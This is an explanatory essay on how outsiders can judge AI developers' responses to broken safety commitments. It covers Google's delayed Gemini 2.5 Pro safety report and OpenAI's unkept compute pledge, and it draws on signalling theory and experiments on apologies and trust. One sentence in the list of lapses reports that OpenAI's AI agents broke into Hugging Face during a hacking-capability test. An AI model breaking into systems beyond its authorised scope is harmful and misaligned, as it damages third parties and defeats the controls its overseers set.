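# Judging the credibility of AI developers' corrections after broken safety commitments

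## Broken safety commitments and the ways developers correct them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. They have kept some and broken others. When they break a promise, they usually respond, and outsiders then have to judge how credible the response is.

In 2023, Google agreed at the White House to publish a safety report for every significant new model. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as beating its rivals on common benchmarks, without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson said that one was "forthcoming", but Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that Google had still not published it a week later. On 16 April the company published a six-page model card, a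 document on how a developer built and tested a model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a spokesperson who called any suggestion of a broken promise "inaccurate". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised to publish a detailed technical report once the model series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

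A longer document appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers nevertheless signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust, and Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

A few terms make episodes like this easier to compare. A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety, whether or not the law can enforce it. A lapse is a failure to keep a commitment. A correction is anything the developer says or does in response to the lapse, whether or not the response is a good one. Google's denial and the six-page card were both corrections in this sense. Follow-through is what the developer does afterwards, compared with what its correction promised.

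### What developers have promised

The White House commitments of July 2023 are eight voluntary pledges that the Biden administration negotiated with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its dangers), protecting unreleased models from theft, and public reporting. Fortune (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

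Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each must also name the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, "in the extreme", must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below that level.

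A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards that each level of capability requires. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for their own revision, and companies do revise them. For example, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

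### Kinds of lapse, kinds of correction

Lapses come in five kinds, which differ mainly in how visible they are and in whether the company admits to them.

- Open breach. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team set up for that research told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close.
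- Late performance. Elon Musk's company xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final safety framework and missed it, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). It published one later.
- Quiet rewording. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI removed a provision from its framework in April 2025 without listing the change. This is a secondary account and a thin one, but quiet edits are the hardest kind of lapse to document.
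- Announced withdrawal. Anthropic retreated from its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026.
- An accident that the commitment was meant to prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking ability. Cyberattack is one of the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers.

A late commitment is hard to tell from a broken one when it has no deadline. Four developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to open their systems to government testers before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit*, but nobody seems to have set a date for it. The Seoul commitments did have a deadline, and some signatories missed it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had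 agreed to publish a framework and had not done so by late 2025. The French company Mistral was one of them, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging it to publish.

Corrections also fall into five kinds, though a single statement often mixes several. The cheapest is an explanation or denial, such as Google's "inaccurate". An apology admits that something went wrong. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by exit agreements under which the company could take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. In the same message he offered a reversal, which means undoing the decision itself: OpenAI would change its exit paperwork, and former staff who had already signed could have their terms changed too. (No safety commitment ruled out such agreements. They matter here because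 former staff are a main source of evidence about lapses, and several of Kahn's informants stayed anonymous for fear of losing their shares.)

A repair supplies what was missing. For example, OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in early 2025 without the usual safety document, then published one some weeks later. A renewed pledge is a new or reworded commitment made after an earlier one failed, like the promises in Google's model card.

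A repair deserves more weight when someone outside the company can confirm its completion without relying on the company's word. Such a repair is verifiable remediation. A published report qualifies, at least as to its existence, because anyone can open it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives 27 June 2025 as the date of the last update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Altman's offer to amend the exit agreements partly qualifies, since a former employee can read the new terms but an ordinary outsider cannot. His statement that OpenAI had never enforced the clause does not qualify. It may well be true, but only the company and the people who left would know.

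### Competence and integrity

Psychologists who study broken trust sort violations by what observers blame for them. Observers blame a competence failure on a lack of skill, care or knowledge, and an integrity failure on dishonesty or on putting another aim before the promise. This distinction entered research on apologies largely through *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004). Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi apply it to organisations, distinguishing performance failures from moral failures.

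The label matters because people respond differently to failures of competence and failures of integrity. Kurt Dirks, one of Kim's co-authors, explained in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that once people attribute a breach to a lack of integrity, they give it more weight than any later show of repentance. Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, summarise the experiments as showing that apology works better than denial after a competence failure, while denial tends to work better after an accusation of deliberate abuse of trust. A company therefore has a motive to describe its lapse as a blunder, or to deny it, whatever happened.

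A developer can often choose whether to present a lapse as a failure of competence or of integrity, because the label depends more on how the lapse is described than on the lapse itself. One study, *Dispositional Attributions and Deterioration of Trust Following Transgression*, calls the distinction "investigator-imposed", meaning that in the laboratory the experimenter decides which kind of failure the subjects will read about. Nobody makes that decision for the public when a real company lapses. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the Gemini report was missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or because it had finished them and had adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. The second explanation suggests a failure of integrity. The first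 could be either kind of failure, since unfinished tests may reflect poor planning or a decision not to delay the launch.

The evidence on OpenAI's computing pledge is similarly mixed. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never set clear metrics for counting the 20%, which sounds like carelessness. The sources also said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips while the team was far below its promised share, which sounds more like a choice. Evidence of whether the people making the decision knew about the promise at the time would settle such cases, but it is usually internal to the company.

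### Why "broken" is so often in dispute

Google's denial had some basis. Many commitments include exceptions that the public overlooks, so anyone claiming that a promise was broken has to read its wording first.

Developers can avoid a safety commitment by arguing that a model falls outside its scope. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They also last only until regulation covers substantially the same ground. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, it explained that the model was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That is a decent argument under the White House wording. The Seoul definition of frontier AI, which covers models that "match or exceed"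 the most advanced ones, probably excludes GPT-4.1 as well. But OpenAI did not meet the expectation that a leading developer would document each major release. It also decided for itself that the model was exempt, and Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had crossed one of OpenAI's risk thresholds.

Google could hardly claim that exemption for Gemini 2.5 Pro, given how it advertised the model. Timing is a better defence, because the White House text requires a report for each significant public release but sets no deadline, and Google was calling the model a "preview". OpenAI made a similar distinction for Deep Research. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, it promised a safety document before it would "expand access", so the first group of users had none. The British lawmakers saw the gap and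 asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would have been unnecessary if the existing text already said so. Their complaint about the card's content is harder to answer, because the White House wording calls for the results of adversarial testing, and Bankston found such results missing from the six-page card.

OpenAI's computing pledge was loosely worded. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which sets a total but no schedule. Kahn's source listed several readings, from 5% a year to a plan under which the Superalignment team would get "1% or 2%" in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1–2%, so on the loosest reading OpenAI was on schedule. The announcement also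 directed the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence, to which "many teams" would contribute, and not strictly to the one team. The pledge still does not look kept, since OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, after refusing its requests, and did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the announcement's wording does not support the claim that OpenAI owed this team a fifth of its chips by May 2024.

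The broadest way out of a Seoul commitment is the right to revise it. The text says a signatory's approach "may evolve", provided the signatory tells the public and gives its reasons, and this applies to every numbered paragraph, including the one about not deploying a model at all. An announced withdrawal with published reasons can therefore be consistent with the commitments, while a quiet rewording is not. This makes more sense for transparency than for safety, since the announced change may be far larger. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might release a riskier model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised the openness, while others were alarmed by the change itself.

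Critics can err in the other direction by treating too much as a commitment. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI of promises it considers broken, compares executives' statements with their companies' actions. Many of the entries pair an opinion, such as Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us", with a later change of tone. The change may be inconsistent, even cynical, but an opinion about risk is not a commitment. Another entry paraphrases a supposed promise by Anthropic not to advance the state of the art. An outsider would need to know the original words and who said them before counting it as a commitment.

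### Forgiveness, accountability and prediction

When a company has clearly broken a safety commitment and has responded, an outsider may be asking whether the company should be forgiven, whether someone should hold it to account, or what it will do next.

Whether to forgive a company and whether to hold it accountable can have different answers because they depend on different facts. Forgiveness depends on motive, harm and remorse, and is mostly up to the people the lapse affected. Accountability depends on what the company owed and what it did, and doesn't require judging its sincerity. Strict liability is the clearest example, because it makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported growing interest in applying it to AI developers, along with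 doubts about whether it would work. A court could make a company pay despite its remorse, and a regulator could excuse a company that acted cynically because its promise was never binding.

Predicting whether a company will keep its commitments in future requires knowing what it did after earlier promises, what it would lose by breaking another, and whether anyone could detect the breach. The company's statements alone are weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' conduct, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

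What follows is mainly about predicting what a developer will do after issuing a correction, which is a separate question from whether the correction is persuasive. An apology can win people over without changing anything inside the company, and real work can follow a grudging statement. Google's response in April 2025 persuaded neither Bankston nor, months later, the lawmakers, but the longer report it had promised did arrive. Anyone who had judged that promise by the company's tone would have wrongly predicted that Google would break it.

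## What signalling theory says about apologies and new pledges

Signalling theory, a part of game theory, studies when an audience should believe someone who knows more than it does. Most of the answers depend on what the sender stands to lose. Google gave up almost nothing by promising a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept the promise, but a company with no intention of writing the report could have published the same sentence. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing to send it and loses nothing if it proves false.

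### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk can still carry some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

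Their model fits an AI developer easily. Suppose a company's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The public wants an accurate estimate, but the company wants that estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, its bias. In the notation of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, θ is the truth and a is the receiver's response, which here is the public's estimate. The public's loss is (θ − a)² and the company's is (θ + b − a)². A company might want only a modest exaggeration if a large one would lead customers and regulators to expect things it couldn't deliver.

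Exact reports don't remain credible here. If the public took them at face value, a company at 0.50 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55. Once the public learned to subtract 0.05, the company would report 0.60, and so on. Coarse grades can remain credible, because claiming the next grade up would often make the company look much safer than it wants to.

The company can convey at most N grades, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. Each grade must be 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it, so the widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47.

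The cut-offs hold because a company exactly at one has no reason to prefer either neighbouring grade. A company at the upper cut-off, for example, wants the public to estimate 0.52. The middle grade leads the public to estimate 0.30, the midpoint of that grade's interval, and the top grade leads it to estimate 0.73. Both estimates miss the company's target by about 0.22. A company slightly below the cut-off prefers the middle grade, and one slightly above prefers the top.

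Three grades reduce the public's average squared error by about four fifths, compared with hearing nothing. The lowest grade covers 13% of the range and the highest covers more than half, so a company reveals much more by admitting it is poor than by calling itself good. An admission of a serious problem therefore deserves more attention than a reassurance, even when the company gives up nothing to make either.

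The number of grades falls as the bias grows, and *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) also describes this loss of information. At b = 0.2 there are two grades, and the lower one covers only the bottom tenth of the range. Two grades are possible only when the formula gives a value below 1. At b = 0.25 it gives exactly 1, so the company can convey nothing at that bias or any larger one.

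N is also only a maximum. Another equilibrium always exists, in which the public ignores every message and the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. A company that has already broken several pledges may end up in that equilibrium, and more free statements won't change that.

The example with three grades assumes that a developer's bias is modest and fixed. A developer may instead want the highest estimate it can get, whatever the truth. The MIT notes cover senders whose preferences don't depend on the truth, and in every equilibrium such a sender is indifferent between all the messages it sends. A developer that always prefers a higher estimate can be indifferent only if every message produces the same estimate, so its messages convey nothing. A company trying to close a funding round or head off a new law may want a high estimate almost regardless of the truth, so the example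 probably overstates how much most corrections convey.

Talk becomes more useful when someone can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, so silence becomes informative. The safest companies gain by publishing their test results. This lowers the average safety of the companies that stay silent, so the next safest have a reason to publish too, and so on down the range. The argument assumes that the results exist and that the public knows they do, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the public didn't know whether there were any.

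### When a cost is informative

Michael Spence's 1973 paper on the job market gave the classic account of how the difficulty of sending a message can make it believable. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able people find education easier, so a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies Spence's point to job candidates, whose signals are credible only to the extent that producing them takes "differential knowledge and effort".

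For a company correcting a lapse, the condition has two halves. The benefit of being believed must exceed what the signal costs a company that means what it says. It must also fall short of what the signal costs a company that doesn't. If B is the benefit and the two costs are c(sincere) and c(insincere), the signal is informative when

c(sincere) < B < c(insincere).

Suppose, with invented figures, that being believed is worth $100 million to a developer. Letting outside inspectors see everything costs a developer that follows its own rules $20 million in staff time. It costs a developer that cuts corners $300 million, because the inspectors will find violations. The first developer invites them and the second refuses. If being believed were worth $400 million, both would invite them, so the invitation would no longer distinguish the two, although the inspectors' findings still would.

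This version assumes that sincere and insincere companies gain equally from being believed, which may be false. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being believed, because it avoids a preventive war and can then dominate its rivals. It would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained state would make.

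The argument also applies to companies, on a smaller scale. A developer that intends to break its new pledge gains public goodwill and whatever it will save by breaking the pledge. If sincere and insincere developers bear the same burden, the insincere one may be more willing to accept it. The burden has to be heavier for the insincere developer, and the most direct way to make it so is to penalize developers for breaking their pledges.

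### Four kinds of cost

Earlier work on international relations, above all by James Fearon, described two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sunk costs. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs to the earlier two. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

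| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investments in more interpretable models |

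The first example in the table, a public commitment to test models, is one that several AI developers have failed to keep. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down. A public pledge meets that definition only if somebody penalizes the company for breaking it, and the White House commitments named nobody to do so. If a breach brings a few days of bad press and no loss of customers, staff or money, the pledge was close to cheap talk. A renewed pledge in the same form should then carry less weight than the original, because outsiders have learned from the first breach how little the company loses by breaking it.

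Public anger is an unreliable penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Investors and customers may also benefit when a developer drops a safety promise to release a better product sooner. The people who dislike the breach need some power over the company, which is one reason to write commitments into contracts or law, where a court can impose the penalty.

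Sunk costs avoid that difficulty because the company has already paid. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 may be an example. A sunk cost may be some evidence of what the company wanted when it paid, but it does not change the company's incentive to break a commitment later.

Many real signals mix several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A developer that sets up a safety laboratory similarly pays for the equipment once and for the researchers every month.

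The credibility of instalment costs depends on the expectation that the sender will keep bearing them. Quek notes that when a sender can stop, the signal may need some form of tied hands to support it. In its computing pledge, OpenAI promised instalments without that support. Handing control of the chips to an outside trustee in July 2023 would have left OpenAI far less room to change its mind.

Reducible costs are less familiar, but they suit corrections well. One version is to pay in advance for part of what the promise requires, so that keeping it becomes cheaper. Quek's example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A developer that hires evaluators and reserves their computing time before announcing a release date does something similar, because it wastes much of that money if it then skips the tests. Another version is escrow, which Patell and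 Guest propose for states. The sender hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options but admit that this kind of escrow has little precedent. They also warn that the assets must be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, which may be enormous.

### Two release decisions

The brief's third case study compares how OpenAI and Anthropic tried to show they took safety seriously. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. According to the brief, the card was a less effective signal than it might have been, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors and overshadowed the card. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product.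 The brief classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concludes that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman reprimanded her over the paper and wrote to colleagues that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". He had a point. Under signalling theory, a director's criticism of her own company is more credible than her praise because she may lose something by criticising it, while praise is expected and carries no risk.

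The comparison is reasonable, though the two acts are not equivalent. A system card gives outsiders information about a product that is coming out anyway. It can be valuable even if it proves nothing about the company's intentions. A delay shows restraint but gives outsiders very little information about the model. It is also hard to say how costly Anthropic's delay was as a signal, because that depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided to wait. Nobody in 2022 knew how large the market for chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have given up much more than it thought.

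### Apologies as signals

People keep asking for apologies, and companies often resist giving them, even though an apology is only words. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) tries to explain why. It models relationships in which one side can't fully observe the other's conduct and is unsure of two of the other's qualities. For a company after a lapse, the natural pair is its skill and its good intentions, which correspond to the competence and integrity failures that psychologists distinguish. An apology that admits fault is more than cheap talk because it damages the company's reputation for skill, though it may improve its reputation for good intentions.

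Ho's model predicts that apologies are more frequent in long relationships, early in relationships, and between well-matched partners. Partners who expect a long or rewarding future have more to save, so they will accept a greater loss of face. Early on, the partners know little about each other, so a single apology can change their opinions considerably. By a developer's fifth apology for the same kind of lapse, the public has already learned from the developer's record most of what it could learn from an apology.

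In a VoxEU column, Ho ranked kinds of apology by how much the speaker sacrifices. An apology with flowers works better the more expensive the flowers are, because reparation is a tangible cost. An apology that adds "it wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective, since it is the easiest to say, but it can work if the speaker proves the excuse in a way that would be hard to fake.

Most company statements after a lapse resemble the second kind. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" was an excuse without an apology, and the benchmark results only partly supported it.

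Ho's account has a gap when applied to companies. A person who admits fault risks embarrassment, but a company also risks lawsuits. Fear of liability could keep a sincere company silent. The legal risk could also make an admission more convincing, unless the company's lawyers have reduced it to a statement of regret that concedes nothing.

### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an outsider's opinion. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 developers have each broken a safety commitment. Forty are reliable, meaning they will keep their next promise, and 60 are not.

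Suppose that 40 out of 100 developers are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 80% of the unreliable ones apologise. Then 36 reliable developers and 48 unreliable ones apologise, so hearing an apology should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer is reliable from 40% to 43% (36 in 84).

Now suppose that 60% of the reliable developers let outside inspectors examine their records and only 10% of the unreliable ones do. That makes 24 reliable developers and six unreliable ones, so the chance that a developer that allows inspection is reliable rises to 24 in 30, or 80%.

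The strength of a signal as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which reliable and unreliable developers send it. A reliable developer is 1.125 times as likely as an unreliable one to apologise, and six times as likely to open its books. How common a signal is doesn't matter by itself, and its warmth matters only where reliable developers find warmth easier to produce.

By the same figures, only four reliable developers fail to apologise, compared with 12 unreliable ones, so the chance that a developer is reliable falls to 25% if it doesn't apologise. Companies may apologise so often, and gain so little by it, because a routine apology hardly helps them but withholding one can hurt them badly.

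A bad record limits how far even a good signal can raise an outsider's confidence. If an outsider starts with a 10% estimate that the developer is reliable, opening the books raises it only to 40%, and an apology raises it to 11%. Imitation also weakens the signal. If 40% of unreliable developers learn to stage an inspection, with friendly inspectors and selected files, then opening the books raises the estimate only to 50% for an outsider who starts at 40%, as in the original example.

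Real outsiders have to guess these rates from a small number of past cases, and they may disagree about which developers turned out to be reliable. The calculation is still useful because it requires anyone impressed by a correction to say how often an insincere company would have made it too.

### When costs mislead

Some commercial sacrifices bring a company enough benefit to make up for the loss. NDTV reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it, for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quoted his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months", and his view that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay. The story is good publicity among customers, recruits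 and regulators for a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

The publicity doesn't make the original decision fake, because in 2022 Anthropic could not have counted on the later credit and the commercial risk was real. But an outsider should subtract the expected value of the publicity from the cost, and treat each retelling as cheap talk about the company's present intentions. Publicity also differs from a properly designed reducible cost, which a company recovers only by keeping its promise. A company can enjoy the publicity from a sacrifice and then break the promise. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and an executive may see marketing in what an official considers a sacrifice.

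A large sum may also be trivial to the company paying it. A $10 million research grant would ruin some organisations, but a developer that gains $1 billion from being believed will pay it whether it is sincere or not. Spence's condition depends on the cost relative to the benefit of being believed, so judging the sum requires an estimate of what the company stands to gain.

A small cost may not make a signal more credible. In survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek had participants rate the credibility of a fictional country's threat of war from 0 to 6. The average rating was 3.42 for a threat with no cost, 2.99 with a small sunk cost and 4.27 with a large one. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Small costs also failed to raise ratings when the mechanism was tied hands or instalment costs. Only with reducible costs did a small cost help, and ratings rose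 from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95 as the cost increased. The experiments did not test whether people judge a company's correction as they judge a fictional threat.

An expensive act unrelated to the lapse is weaker evidence than its price suggests. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts Spence's signals with "burned money", pure waste that costs every sender the same regardless of what the sender privately knows. Burning money can show how much a company wants to be believed, but this is useful only if sincere companies want to be believed more than insincere ones do. Patell and Guest give reasons to expect the opposite.

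Suppose a developer has denied its safety team the chips it promised, and then gives a large sum to a children's hospital. The gift is welcome, but a developer that still had no intention of supplying the chips could make it just as easily. Supplying the chips would cost about the same and be far more informative, because the developer would be giving up what it had preferred to keeping its promise. Ho's advice about expensive flowers therefore needs qualifying when the injured party wanted something else.

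Most signalling models assume that the sender's character stays fixed, and Patell and Guest show that a signal can lose its credibility when that assumption fails. Companies, like governments, change their staff and aims. Patell and Guest add that conduct under present constraints may not predict conduct after a large gain in power. Anthropic was a small company with no product on the market when it delayed in 2022, so the delay is much weaker evidence about the company that retreated from its pause commitment in February 2026. Outsiders should therefore give old sacrifices less weight and prefer arrangements that still bind a company after its leaders or incentives change.

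Finally, a sincere company may be unable to afford the signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned developers can't afford better practices. A small developer that delays its model for six months may run out of money, while a rich one loses only some revenue. In Spence's terms, the signal then costs the sincere company more than the benefit it brings, so the company behaves like an insincere one.

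Suppose, in the invented example, that inspections are so expensive that only 15% of reliable developers and 2.5% of unreliable ones open their books. Reliable developers are still six times as likely to open them, so open books still raise the chance that a developer is reliable from 40% to 80%. But closed books now lower that chance only to 37%, compared with 23% in the original example. The absence of a costly signal is therefore much weaker evidence against a company that couldn't have afforded it than against one that easily could.

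Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring the same inspections of every developer, so that accepting them puts no company at a competitive disadvantage. Agreeing to an inspection would then reveal much less about a company's intentions, and outsiders would have to rely on what the inspectors found.

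## Experiments on apologies, promises and lost trust

Signalling theory describes what a careful audience should conclude from an apology or a new pledge. Psychologists have tested how people actually react by showing them a lapse, varying the response to it and measuring how much trust is left. The lapses ranged from a misfiled tax return to a recall of electric pianos, and most participants were students, so applying the results to AI developers takes some judgement.

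Most of the experiments measure beliefs about the offender, such as how honest or able they seem. Some also measure whether people would depend on the offender, for example by hiring them or handing over money. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always.

### Apologising and denying

Kim and colleagues asked 200 undergraduate and business students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her last employer had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. She had allegedly done this either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a competence failure) or on purpose (an integrity failure), depending on the version. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it wouldn't happen again, or denied everything and blamed office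 politics.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings of her integrity and of the likelihood of hiring her, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the students knew | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
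|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused of ignorance, no proof | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Accused of intent, no proof | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Accused of ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Accused of intent, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Accused of ignorance, found innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Accused of intent, found innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

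When there was no proof, apologising for ignorance left the applicant's integrity rating about a point higher than denying it did, but apologising for a deliberate act left the rating 1.66 points lower than denying it did. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of intent alone cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. Measured against the pilot group's ratings, a denial in the main study recovered about three quarters of that loss and an apology about a fifth.

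Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single event. One excellent performance is good evidence of ability, because an incapable person couldn't have managed it, while one poor performance could be a bad day. But one honest act proves little about a person's honesty, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, whereas observers assume that an honest person would never cheat. By apologising for a deliberate wrong, the applicant therefore confirmed the most damaging fact about herself, that she had been dishonest.

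The tax return was the same in every version, so the 2.59-point gap between the two apologies gives an idea of how much a company could gain by describing its lapse as a mistake.

Proof of guilt made denial more damaging, though not on every measure. When the board found that the applicant had misfiled on purpose, students who had heard her deny it rated her integrity no lower than students who had heard her confess. Kim and colleagues call this leniency towards liars irrational. But the students who had heard the denial were much less willing to hire her, by 1.25 points, and hiring is the measure closest to a real decision. Students may have thought a deliberate cheat had little integrity whether or not she also lied, and still preferred to hire one who confessed.

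### What a promise adds

The applicant's apology included an assurance that it wouldn't happen again, so Kim's experiments can't separate the effect of apologizing from that of promising to do better. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the two effects in a game with real money.

In each of seven rounds, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The 262 players, nearly all students aged 19 to 22, believed the partner was another participant, but the experimenters had scripted the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9, an even split, in every later round. Players saw the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money. At the end, they received their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

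Before the third round, some players received a written promise that their partner would return $9 every time. Others received an apology ("I really screwed up"), both messages, or no message. The measure of trust was the share of players who passed their money.

Among players who had received no earlier messages, the promise raised that share by 58 percentage points in the third round, compared with silence. The advantage fell to 35 points in the fourth round, 15 in the fifth and 7 in the sixth, a difference that could have been due to chance. By then the players who had heard nothing had seen the partner split the money fairly three times, and they trusted the partner almost as much. Fair behaviour would therefore have restored trust without the promise, but more slowly.

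The apology on its own added 6 points in the third round, which could also have been chance. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the effect was so small. Their apology included no explanation or compensation. Their players had actually been cheated in a game played for money, whereas earlier experiments had mostly asked people to judge an imaginary offence. The two groups that received only an apology also took part later than the other groups, so differences between the two sets of students may have affected the result.

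Half the players had also received false promises in the first two rounds. Before the first round, the partner offered to return $12, then returned nothing. Before the second, the partner wrote, "I'll really return $12 this time." Players who read this passed their money 35 percentage points more often in the second round than players who had received no messages. The partner again returned nothing.

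The earlier deception removed most of the next promise's effect. In the third round, a promise made deceived players about 7 percentage points more likely to pass their money, compared with 58 points for the others. Deception also slowed the recovery of trust through good behaviour. Among players who received no further messages, those who had been deceived were 36 points less likely to pass their money in the sixth round, after three fair returns. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but this relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the end of the game. The players saw only a few fair rounds, and a longer record might have restored more trust.

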